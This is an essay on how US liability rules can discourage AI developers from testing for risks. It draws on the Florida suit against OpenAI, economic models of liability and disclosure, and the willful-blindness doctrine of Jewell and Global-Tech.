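# Strategic Ignorance: How Liability Can Discourage Companies from Looking for AI Risks

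## What is strategic ignorance, and which legal rules turn on what a company knows?

Strategic ignorance is the practice of avoiding learning or recording information that a person or company would be worse off having. For a company, the disadvantage is often legal. Many rules of American law impose greater liability on a business for a harm it foresaw than for one it never discovered, so its managers can have a reason not to investigate a suspicion. Companies that build AI systems face this problem whenever their staff propose testing for harm.

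Suppose a developer's staff suspect that its chatbot worsens some users' mental health. They propose a trial that would give a thousand people the chatbot for a month and measure their loneliness and their dependence on it. If the trial finds no harm, the company has some reassurance. If it finds harm, the company can change the product, but it also has a damaging report that would not exist without the trial. An injured user who sues can demand that report in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Unless the company can claim legal privilege for the report, the user's lawyer can obtain it and read the worst paragraph to a jury.

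OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced something like this choice and went ahead with the research. OpenAI says that its own team ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and that the MIT Media Lab, a university laboratory, ran a randomized trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), whose primary authors were OpenAI staff, reports both studies. The trial also has its own paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025). On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses the trial against the company, citing its finding that participants who spent more time per day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less with real people and depended more on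 the chatbot emotionally. The complaint does not include Fang and colleagues' caution that it is not always clear whether the effects of chatbot use are good or bad.

The episode illustrates the dilemma a bit less well than it seems to. The trial was public, so nobody needed discovery to get it. The Florida Attorney General also cites more than a dozen studies by outsiders, and uses the MIT trial to show that ChatGPT is dangerous, not that OpenAI knew it was. To show knowledge, the state relies partly on OpenAI's own 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe input with advice on committing crimes. The state argues that OpenAI has therefore known of the danger for years. These are allegations, and OpenAI says that it has safeguards for sensitive conversations and keeps improving them. But a company lawyer reading the complaint would easily notice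 that the state is using a candid sentence in a technical report as evidence against the company that wrote it.

### Four behaviours that pass for ignorance

The developer could choose not to investigate whether the chatbot does harm, and then nobody inside or outside the company would know. That is ignorance in the literal sense, though it may be deliberate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recounts research on Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" beneath formal compliance. The phrase suggests that people knew enough to avoid looking in certain places.

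Staff could also learn of the harm and not record it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) cites published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who notice a possible liability in a design and email a supervisor about it. Casper and colleagues expect companies to suppress documentation of dangers unless the law requires it. If the engineer and supervisor leave no record, they still know about the problem, but the company has no proof that they knew. Once both have left, the company may actually become ignorant of it.

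A company can also have a finding on file that never reaches the people who make decisions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 proposal for insuring AI systems, reports that in cyber insurance, investigators' findings are withheld because sharing them would create evidence of negligence. It expects the same to happen with AI but has not observed it. In an example from AI, the Florida Attorney General alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the board in December 2022 about a product release that had not completed a required safety review. In such cases, some employees know things that the decision-makers do not. Whether "the company" knew depends on how a court combines the knowledge of the people who work there.

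The last behaviour is not disclosing to outsiders, which should not be called ignorance. In August 2026 lawyers for 29 states accused Meta, the owner of Instagram, of concealing internal research which showed that the app was addictive to teenagers, according to *Meta accused of hiding evidence that Instagram is addictive to teenagers* in Scottish Legal News. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) describes one document, aired in court, that called teenagers "hooked". If the states were right, Meta had studied the risk and concealed what it found. Outsiders can find it hard to tell concealment from ignorance. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of large companies' public statements about AI, estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risks. Some of those companies may never have considered the question,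 while others may have extensive internal records on it.

So "ignorance" describes cases where a company never ran a trial or nobody told an executive about a risk. Warnings that nobody wrote down belong in the same category for practical purposes, because a court examining the records years later likewise finds nothing.

### Where a company's knowledge changes the result

Many claims against an AI developer rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and hesitate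 to extend the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose it on AI makers, at least if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Product liability, the law of defective goods, combines negligence and strict liability in a mix that varies by state.

Under pure strict liability, whether a company must compensate a victim does not depend on what it knew. Under most other rules it does, and the knowledge can be actual or constructive. Actual knowledge is what a plaintiff or prosecutor proves the company knew. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats the company as knowing because a reasonable company would have found it out. A company has much less to gain from not looking for risks when a rule accepts constructive knowledge.

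**Breach of duty.** Negligence is a rule of this kind because a court asks what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done, so saying "we never checked" can amount to an admission. In its negligence count, Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT adequately. Actual knowledge still matters as evidence, because it is hard for a company to call a risk unforeseeable after describing it in writing. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that many developers' acknowledgment that third parties could misuse AI will help plaintiffs show that such misuse was foreseeable.

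**Failure to warn.** A company can warn only about dangers that it knows of or could discover. The Florida Attorney General files this claim under strict liability, yet alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known" of the harms, which is negligence language. Before running its trial, our developer could argue that the danger was speculative. Afterwards, a plaintiff could point to a measured effect, the date the company learned of it, and the users who had received no warning since then.

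The claim that a company told the public its product was safe while knowing otherwise is closely related to failure to warn. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta on that theory, and Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight states are now using the case as a template against OpenAI. Proof of actual knowledge is powerful in such a case, but the plaintiff may not need it. In Florida, if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, its violation of the consumer protection statute counts as "willful" and carries a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

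**Punitive damages** are damages beyond compensation, which courts award for especially blameworthy conduct such as ignoring a known danger. A company's own documents can hurt it most here. Florida reserves the right to seek punitive damages under its gross negligence count, which alleges "conscious disregard" for the safety of others. To support that count, it claims that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had urged. Casper and colleagues cite an older precedent about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, as a case that a company lost after its staff had discussed a risk in documents the other side could obtain. A company can hardly consciously disregard a danger it has never noticed, so ignorance protects it better against punitive damages than against a finding of breach.

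**Criminal intent.** Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the line often runs between recklessness and negligence. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, a 2025 paper on how to measure what a corporation knows, offers a pair of AI examples. In *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a company that deploys a high-stakes system with no validation procedure whatever is reckless, since it is aware of the gap in its own process. A company whose medical AI performs badly because it learned mainly from one demographic group, and which never built the means to discover this, is negligent. If courts agreed, a total refusal to test would be a poor shield against a criminal charge, while patchy testing might be a fairly good one. (The doctrine of willful blindness narrows the gap further for those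 who avoid confirming what they already strongly suspect.)

**Reporting and notice duties.** Some duties do not exist until the company has information. The federal Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to inform the regulator immediately once it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a seriously hazardous defect. Under that wording, a firm that never obtains such information has nothing to report. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, the operator of a service that is not directed to children must notify parents and get their consent only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's personal information. So a general-purpose service that asks every user's age may acquire duties that a service that never asks can try to deny. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check,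 and argues that OpenAI has actual knowledge anyway because the press has widely reported children's use of it. The court will have to decide whether press coverage can establish actual knowledge.

### Honest ignorance, and studies not worth running

Much ignorance is not strategic. Nobody may have thought of the risk, or there may have been no way to measure it. A company that did think of it may also sensibly decide that a particular study would cost too much for what it would reveal.

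American courts can judge that last case by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owners at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. The reasoning, according to Kierans and colleagues, was that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. The same comparison works for a study, except that a study prevents harm only if it finds something and somebody acts on it. Suppose our developer's trial would cost $2 million and had a one in ten chance of revealing a harm that a free design change would prevent. If the harm to users came to $5 million, the trial would be worth $500,000 on average, and skipping it would be reasonable. If the harm came to $100 million, the trial would be worth $10 million, and skipping it would be unreasonable. A company that counts only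 its own losses, rather than the harm to users, will get a smaller number and run fewer studies, even if it has never considered lawsuits.

A company's ignorance is strategic if it skipped a study that it would have run had no court or regulator ever been able to see the result. By this test, one of the allegations against OpenAI probably doesn't describe strategic ignorance. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company gave its GPT-4o model one week of safety evaluation when the model needed months, because it wanted to launch a day before Google released a competing model. That may well be negligence if true, but the alleged motive is speed, and the company would presumably have been in the same hurry if its test results had been immune from discovery. Reforms aimed at strategic ignorance would do little about a company in that position.

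A company's motive for not studying a risk usually leaves little evidence, and a missing study looks the same whatever the reason for it. Constructive knowledge partly avoids this problem because a court can consider what a reasonable company would have found out without determining why this one didn't.

### The dilemma

The law has good reasons to punish a known risk more heavily. A company that reads its trial results and changes nothing is more culpable than one that missed the problem, and it was also better placed to prevent the harm. But the heavier penalty depends on knowledge, which a company can avoid acquiring. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) identified an early version of this problem in AI. Liability for a false statement can depend on knowing that it is false. A developer may gain that knowledge by having people review its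 model's output, so the rules may discourage the feedback that would correct the model. A more recent opinion piece in Transformer, *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, predicts that the threat of lawsuits will make chatbot companies cut back on work to detect suicidal users. It relies mostly on an analogy with social media companies, which responded to regulatory pressure by suppressing discussion of suicide.

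Axios presents the opposite case, that liability gives companies a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. Henderson and colleagues concede that the duty of reasonable care encourages companies to do this. I don't think either side is simply wrong, because they are considering different legal rules.

Florida's complaint against OpenAI contains both kinds. In one count, the state blames the company for testing too little, which gives developers a reason to test. The gross negligence count, in which Florida accuses OpenAI of overriding its own scientists, gives them a reason to collect fewer warnings.

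A company that tests its product and fixes everything it finds does well on both counts, but companies can seldom fix everything. The trial might reveal a harm that the developer can reduce but can't eliminate without withdrawing a product that helps most of its users. If the developer kept selling the product, it would do so knowing that the product hurts a few of them. The trial could also help people whom the chatbot harmed before the trial began. Plaintiffs must show that the developer's conduct caused their injury, which van der Merwe and colleagues expect to be difficult with AI, and the company's own data might provide some of the evidence.

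If legislators dropped the extra penalty for known risks, a company that read a report warning of a danger and carried on would pay no more than one that honestly missed the danger. But keeping the penalty gives developers who suspect a risk a reason not to investigate it.

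## When does it pay a company not to look for a risk?

A company gains from ignorance when testing for a risk and dealing with what the test finds would cost more than not testing. An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows how much this depends on the liability rule.

A developer can test its product for a hazard at a cost of 1. The chance that the hazard exists is 0.1. If it exists and nobody does anything about it, it will cause harm of 100. A fix costing 20 would remove 80% of that harm, leaving 20. (The developer could also install the fix without testing, but it would then spend 20 to prevent harm that averages only 8.)

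If the developer doesn't look, there is a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 100, so the harm averages 10. If it looks, society pays 1 for the test and has a one-in-ten chance of bearing another 20 for the fix and 20 in harm that the fix doesn't prevent. The total averages 5, so the developer should look, but it will decide based on its own costs rather than society's.

| Liability rule | Developer's average cost if it looks | Developer's average cost if it doesn't | Does it look? |
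|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Liability only for known, unfixed hazards | 3 | 0 | No |
| Negligence with constructive knowledge | 3 | 10 × the chance of liability for not testing | Only if that chance exceeds 0.3 |
| Strict liability, with damages multiplied by *m* for known hazards | 3 + 2*m* | 10 | Only if *m* is below 3.5 |

Under strict liability the developer bears all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's. American courts rarely apply this rule in its pure form to defective products. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* explains that they reduce the award if the victim was negligent too. In 1996 courts reduced a minority of awards, by an average of 43%. Even if every award shrank by that much, the developer would still pay less if it looked (about 4.1) than if it didn't (about 5.7).

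Suppose instead the developer is liable only for hazards it knew about and left unfixed. If it tests, it will fix whatever it finds, because leaving the hazard alone would cost it 100 in damages. It therefore pays 1 for the test and an average of 2 for the fix, while the victims bear the remaining harm. If it never tests, it pays nothing, which saves it 3 but leaves the victims worse off by 8.

Negligence with constructive knowledge gives the developer some reason to look. If the developer tests for the hazard and fixes it, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it again pays 3. If it skips the test, it escapes liability only when the victims fail to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have run the test. Ignorance is worthwhile only if the chance of escaping liability is above 70%, or above 62.5% if the court awards only the 80 of harm that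 testing and fixing would have prevented.

The multiplier *m* stands for punitive damages. A developer that looks pays extra for the 20 of harm that remains after the fix, because it knew about the hazard. The quality of the fix matters a great deal, because if it removed only half the harm, any multiplier above 1.4 would be enough to stop the developer from looking. But if courts multiplied damages only when a company had left a known hazard unfixed, the developer would never pay the multiplied sum, and looking would cost it 5 however large *m* was. Punitive damages discourage testing in this example only because the developer expects a jury to punish it for harm that remains after a reasonable fix.

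### How much knowledge a court presumes

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed a general version of the problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes his results and extends his model. Shavell found that under strict liability, companies investigate as much as they should and then take the right precautions. Under negligence, the outcome depends on how much knowledge the court presumes when deciding what care the company owed.

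If a court judges a company's care only by what the company actually knew, companies investigate too little. In the example, a developer that knew nothing had no good reason to spend 20 on a fix, so it met the standard by doing nothing. The result is the same as when companies are liable only for known hazards. A court can correct this by treating the failure to investigate as negligence in itself, or by presuming that the company knew whatever was worth finding out.

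It can also overcorrect, by presuming that companies always investigate even when investigating costs more than it is worth. Suppose the test costs 7 instead of 1. Society is then slightly better off without it, since looking costs 11 in total and not looking costs 10. The developer would still pay for the test, because it faces a cost of 9 if it looks and 10 if it doesn't. Looking costs the developer 2 less than it costs society because the victims bear the harm that remains after the fix, once the developer has taken reasonable care. Shavell and Louis Kaplow made the general point in another 1992 article, on when people should seek legal advice. A company that meets the standard of care avoids liability altogether, so it may spend more on information than the information is worth to society.

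These results assume that courts make no mistakes. Some of the rules also require a court to establish whether the company had investigated, which is hard if the company ran a test and kept no record of it. In the example, a court that never erred would hold the developer liable every time the developer skipped the test, so the developer would always run it. If courts do err, the negligence rule still leads the developer to run the test as long as the chance of being held liable for skipping it stays above roughly 0.3.

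### Why forcing companies to publish results can reduce testing

Requiring companies to publish every test result, so that they can't hide bad ones, can discourage them from testing. Companies decide whether to test before they know what they will find, and a duty to publish makes a bad finding more damaging to them.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this decision. Each company can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. The price of learning varies between companies, and buyers can't see that price or whether a company has paid it. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that companies aren't liable for harm, which isolates the effect of disclosure. If disclosure is voluntary, a company will publish a good result and hide a bad one. Silence makes buyers only somewhat wary, because they can't tell whether a silent company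 found a bad result or never tested.

Suppose a company earns a profit of 3 when neither it nor its buyers know how dangerous its product is. A test is equally likely to give a good result, which raises profit to 6, or a bad one, which cuts it to 1. If the company must publish the result, testing raises its average profit from 3 to 3.5, so it will pay no more than 0.5 for a test. If it may stay silent, buyers mark down silent products, and a silent company earns, say, 2.3. The company can then test and publish only a good result, which gives it an equal chance of earning 6 or 2.3. That averages 4.15, compared with 2.3 without testing, so the test is worth 1.85. If a test costs 1, the company will run it only when the law allows it to withhold the result.

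Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, a test is always worth more to a company when disclosure is voluntary. Companies that are free to hide bad results therefore run more tests. Some of those tests show that a product is safer than people thought, so more people buy it and benefit. But other people buy a dangerous product whose maker knew it was dangerous. Either effect can be larger, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple conditions that determine which, so they don't conclude that secrecy is better for the public.

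In the model, the company chooses its precautions before it learns the test result, so a test can change the price and who buys the product but never leads to a fix. This is an important limit for someone worried about safety, because in the earlier example the whole benefit of looking comes from the fix. A company that tests in secret and repairs what it finds does some good that Polinsky and Shavell's calculation leaves out, which somewhat strengthens the case against forced disclosure. But secrecy also removes one of the pressures on the company to make the repair.

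Adding negligence to the model changes little. Companies take the required care, so they don't pay for the harm, and buyers still want to know how large it is. Under strict liability, a duty to publish doesn't affect testing. Buyers expect full compensation, so a bad result doesn't deter them, and the company still wants the information to set its price. Polinsky and Shavell add that if users can protect themselves, such as by taking a drug only with meals, a strictly liable company will want to publish even bad results.

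This argument depends heavily on the cost of testing, which gives silent companies an excuse for not having tested. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, the working paper that preceded their 1985 article, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) considered the case where testing is free. Buyers who know this can assume that any silent company has tested and disliked the result. The silent company with the least bad result then gains by publishing it, and so does the next, until only the worst stay silent. A duty to publish interrupts this process. Any law-abiding company that has tested must now say so, so a silent one can credibly claim not to know. The duty can therefore make it safe for a company to remain ignorant when it wasn't safe before.

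However, companies seldom start from complete ignorance. One that already suspects a problem expects a bad result and has more to lose by testing. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that buyers would then treat a decision not to test as a bad sign. Research on sales of assets suggests that prior suspicion weakens the case for compulsory disclosure. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) report that Shavell found compulsory disclosure ideal when buyer and seller start with the same information, and they show that it is not ideal when the seller starts with more.

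Heavier penalties for concealment may not solve the problem either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) presents a model of asset sales in which sellers disclose what they know less often as the damages for withholding it rise. One possible reason is that buyers will pay more for an asset with an undisclosed value if they expect to recover damages later. A regulator could avoid the problem by ordering exactly the right tests, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do so.

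### Bankruptcy, untraced harm, insurance and reputation

The worked example assumed a developer that could pay any damages. If it has assets of only 40, the expected cost of ignorance under strict liability is at most a tenth of 40, or 4, while looking still costs 5. Any developer with assets below 50 will choose not to look. Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof."

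This problem is worse for larger hazards. If the harm were 1,000 and the developer had assets of 100, the fix would still leave harm of 200, enough to bankrupt the developer. Testing would cost the developer 1 and save it nothing, although society's average cost would fall from 100 to 23. Even strict liability may therefore give a developer no financial reason to look for catastrophic AI risks.

Victims may also fail to trace their injuries to the product. If they succeed only 25% of the time, a strictly liable developer pays 2.5 on average if it doesn't look for the risk and 3.5 if it does. It will look once victims have more than a 37.5% chance of tracing their injuries. But if the developer's own report would let every victim prove the cause, looking costs the full 5, and the developer will look only if victims had more than a 50% chance of proving it without the report.

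Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If an insurer charges a flat premium of 10 whether or not the developer tests, testing adds 3 to the developer's costs and saves it nothing. Most insurers would try to reward precautions, but Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may prefer not to know about a risk even when insurers can see what precautions it takes.

Without a test, the strictly liable developer pays a premium of 10 and faces no further cost. If it tests, it has a 90% chance of paying only 1 and a 10% chance of paying 41, which covers the test, the fix and a premium of 20 for the remaining harm. Its average cost is then 5, but a cautious company might still prefer to pay a certain 10. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk and describe an insurance policy that would remove it. Every customer pays the same premium, and the insurer refunds the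 extra cost of precautions to those whose tests show they need them. In the example, the developer would pay a premium of 4 and 1 for the test, a certain total of 5.

Companies also test for commercial reasons. A developer that is liable only for known, unfixed hazards needs a further benefit worth 3 on average before it will look. Since it finds the hazard one time in ten, early discovery must save it 30 each time. A saving that large is plausible if the fault would otherwise force the company to recall the product or rebuild it after launch. A public accident might cost it as much in lost customers. Concern for reputation can also discourage testing, because a leaked report may do as much damage as an accident. A company has little to fear from a leak if it can fix the hazard cheaply and completely, but more if the fix is only partial.

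### Would liability make AI developers test more?

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability would encourage developers to look for risks. Developers know their own systems better than regulators do, and a developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to search for dangers that no regulation lists. Weil expects such developers to invest more in testing and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) before releasing a model, and perhaps before giving it to their own staff to use widely. Once a regulator has approved a system, its developer has limited reason to keep investing in safety, but liability maintains that incentive for as long as people use the system.

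According to Weil, liability matters most when the victims are not customers, such as strangers whose identities an AI agent steals. They can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, as harmed users can, at least if they notice the harm and can switch easily.

Much of this argument depends on strict liability. Weil doubts that negligence would achieve as much, because courts ask narrow questions about reasonable care. After a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil predicts that courts will similarly ask whether an AI developer followed well-established safety practices. A developer that skipped an unusual test would then have a low chance of being held liable, quite possibly below the 0.3 that the example requires. Unusual tests may also be the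 ones that find hazards nobody has thought of.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island proposal, Senate Bill 358, to avoid this problem. Victims would have to show that the AI system's conduct would have been a tort, meaning a civil wrong, if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. They would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and the developer would pay whether or not it had looked for the risk. Companies that modify models could still have a reason not to test, since testing might reveal the behaviour and make it foreseeable to them. The proposal limits this advantage of ignorance by using a constructive knowledge standard, which covers what they *could* reasonably have foreseen.

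The Transformer article predicts the opposite, that lawsuits will discourage work to detect suicidal users. This fits the example when the company must pay extra because it knew of the risk, and some harm remains that it can't prevent. An American developer may face such penalties and negligence liability at the same time.

Suppose there is an even chance that a court would hold the developer liable for not testing, so that not testing has an expected cost of 5. Testing and fixing costs 3 if juries always accept the fix as reasonable, but suppose one jury in four would reject it and award a multiple of the remaining harm. If the award were three times that harm, the expected cost of testing and fixing would be 4.5, and the developer would test. If it were five times the harm, the expected cost would rise to 5.5, and the developer would choose not to test. The decision therefore depends on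 how the developer expects juries to treat a company that found a danger and only partly fixed it.

A broader objection is that the evidence of tort law's deterrent effect is mixed. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that market pressure and regulation already push the makers of many widely sold products towards safety, so liability may add too little to justify its legal costs. Insurance may also weaken deterrence, because the people who make the decisions may not pay the damages themselves. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies which found that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, had to pay personally in only thirteen cases in twenty-five years. But insurers can restore some of the incentive by raising the premiums of customers with bad records.

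If companies barely respond to the threat of damages, liability will do little either to encourage testing or to discourage it. The discouraging effect could still be the stronger of the two. The average cost of future accidents is abstract and may fall on the managers' successors. A damaging report is easier to imagine, and a company lawyer can warn managers about it before they commission the test.

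## Can a company be liable for what it chose not to learn?

A company that avoids a damaging report may still be liable for the harm that the report would have revealed. Where a rule requires knowledge, courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoided a fact as having known it. In negligence cases, they can rely on constructive knowledge, which means what the company should have known. Both rules work better against a company that stopped investigating a risk than against one that never investigated it.

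### Willful blindness

Courts call deliberate avoidance of a fact willful blindness. The leading American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States, and he drove it across the border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he hadn't known about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew of the compartment and had chosen not to find out what it held.

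The statute punished only people who acted knowingly. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they know things even when they are not certain of them. It also expected drug traffickers to exploit any rule that made deliberate ignorance a defense.

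The court drew on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote for legislatures to adopt. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it doesn't exist. Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, dissented with three colleagues because the jury instruction omitted both conditions. In his example, a mother hands her child a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may purposely carry it home without looking inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both conditions. Under it, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant was merely negligent, careless or foolish.

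In 2011 the Supreme Court applied willful blindness to a civil patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any American patent, but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and gave Pentalpha a favorable opinion. Pentalpha's chief executive, who was named on many American patents, couldn't explain why he hadn't told the lawyer about the copying. The Court could think of no motive except to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability.

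Under the Court's two-part test, a defendant is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The lower court had found Pentalpha liable for "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak because it required no active effort to stay ignorant, but upheld the verdict because Pentalpha had made such an effort. Simons (2022) expected the decision to encourage courts to use willful blindness more widely in both civil and criminal law.

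The requirement of deliberate action makes the test stricter than the Model Penal Code, which doesn't require that the defendant avoided anything. But what counts as a deliberate action is not entirely clear, because the Court found an omission especially telling. Pentalpha's chief executive had not told the lawyer where the design came from. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against a company that commissioned a safety review and withheld the worrying data from the reviewers. It is harder to predict whether a court would count a simple decision not to commission a review as a deliberate action.

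### Three AI companies

Suppose that three developers each advertise a chatbot as safe for lonely people, and that each chatbot makes some of them lonelier. Prosecutors charge each company with knowingly deceiving its customers. (Willful blindness matters only when a rule requires knowledge, so it adds little to an ordinary negligence claim.)

One developer ran a small pilot study, got a bad result and cancelled the full trial because its lawyers warned that plaintiffs could obtain the data. Cancelling for that reason looks like a deliberate action to avoid learning a fact. But the test also requires that the managers believed harm was highly probable, and one bad pilot may not have convinced them. Suppose they initially saw a 10% chance that the chatbot was harmful, and that the pilot would give a bad result 80% of the time if it was harmful and 20% of the time if it wasn't. One bad result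 should then raise their estimate to about 31%, and a second from an independent pilot would raise it to 64%. A company that stops after one bad pilot is therefore less likely to be found liable under this test than one that stops after two.

Some philosophers think a suspicion of 31% should be enough. Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, imagine a stranger who pays three tourists to carry suitcases home and assures them that two of the three are empty. Each tourist thinks his own suitcase is probably harmless, yet Husak and Callender consider all three willfully ignorant. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, likewise faults the Model Penal Code for leaving out someone who sees a 30 or 40% chance of drugs and deliberately avoids checking. Sarch also thinks the Code wrongly includes some people, such as someone who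 thinks drugs are 60% likely but has no feasible way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant.

Another developer never set up a research team. Its managers may have had no particular suspicion about loneliness, and a sincere belief that the chatbot was safe would protect them, however careless it was. They also took no step to avoid confirming a suspicion. A prosecutor would probably fail on both parts of the test, unless the managers had rejected a proposal that described the danger and recommended a research team, and had done so to stay ignorant. Sarch's *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017) argues that courts should treat ignorance as knowledge in some cases like this. If they do so for willful ignorance because it is as culpable as knowledge, then to be consistent they must do the same for egregious forms of reckless ignorance.

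The remaining developer has a research team, but its managers have asked not to hear about bad results. Sarch's main example is similar. The chief executive of a car company suspects that middle managers are falsifying emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters, never to mention the matter to him again, and to avoid discussing it with any engineer who might know. Sarch concludes that if prosecutors charged the executive with aiding the fraud, his ignorance would be no defense.

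An executive who asks not to be told something also gives prosecutors a witness, because the person asked could testify about the request. Mosley and Wise (2008) describe a hypothetical chief executive who tells the finance chief not to tell him too much. They think that if there is no evidence that the executive contrived to stay ignorant, the defense has a strong argument that the judge shouldn't give the jury a willful blindness instruction. A manager who quietly stops inviting researchers to meetings would therefore be safer than one who explains why.

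### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Courts punish willful blindness because they consider it as culpable as knowledge, a claim that legal philosophers call the equal culpability thesis. If the thesis is false, a court that convicts a willfully blind executive punishes them for a crime they didn't quite commit. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, made this objection again in his dissent in *Global-Tech*, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy to people they consider equally blameworthy.

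Husak and Callender agree that willful ignorance need not amount to knowledge. They compare two men, Smith and Jones, who each find a gem and believe on the same evidence that it is a diamond. Jones also has a ruby, which only a diamond can scratch, but he doesn't test his gem on it because he doesn't want to know the answer. Avoiding the test gives him no more evidence than Smith has, so if Smith doesn't know that his gem is a diamond, neither does Jones. Courts therefore need a separate argument that people like Jones deserve the same punishment as people who know. Husak and Callender found that courts and scholars often asserted this but seldom defended it. They expected culpability to vary from case to case, with some willfully ignorant defendants less culpable than knowing ones and a few perhaps more culpable.

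Their own definition of willful ignorance would protect many companies. It requires a well-founded suspicion, a quick, reliable and ordinary way to learn the truth, and a conscious desire to stay ignorant to avoid blame or liability. Looking inside a suitcase takes seconds, but a four-week trial with a thousand people isn't quick, though it may be reliable, and some AI risks have no ordinary test.

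The motive requirement could also excuse Sarch's car executive, if he really cared more about his headquarters than about deniability. A company whose ignorance is strategic meets this requirement by definition, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the motive. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether to require it. Sarch cites decisions from the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits that do, while the Ninth Circuit has explicitly rejected the requirement.

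People can also have respectable reasons to avoid knowledge. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes criminal defense lawyers who never ask their clients "Did you do it?" and who cut off any client too eager to confess. Luban distinguishes the fox, who intends to do wrong and stays ignorant to protect himself from blame, from the ostrich, who avoids the truth out of weakness and might behave well if he had to face it. A developer that would have sold its chatbot whatever the trial found is a fox, and seems about as culpable as a developer that knew. A developer that would have withdrawn the chatbot after a bad result is an ostrich, and seems less culpable, but its ignorance does more harm because the trial would have protected its users.

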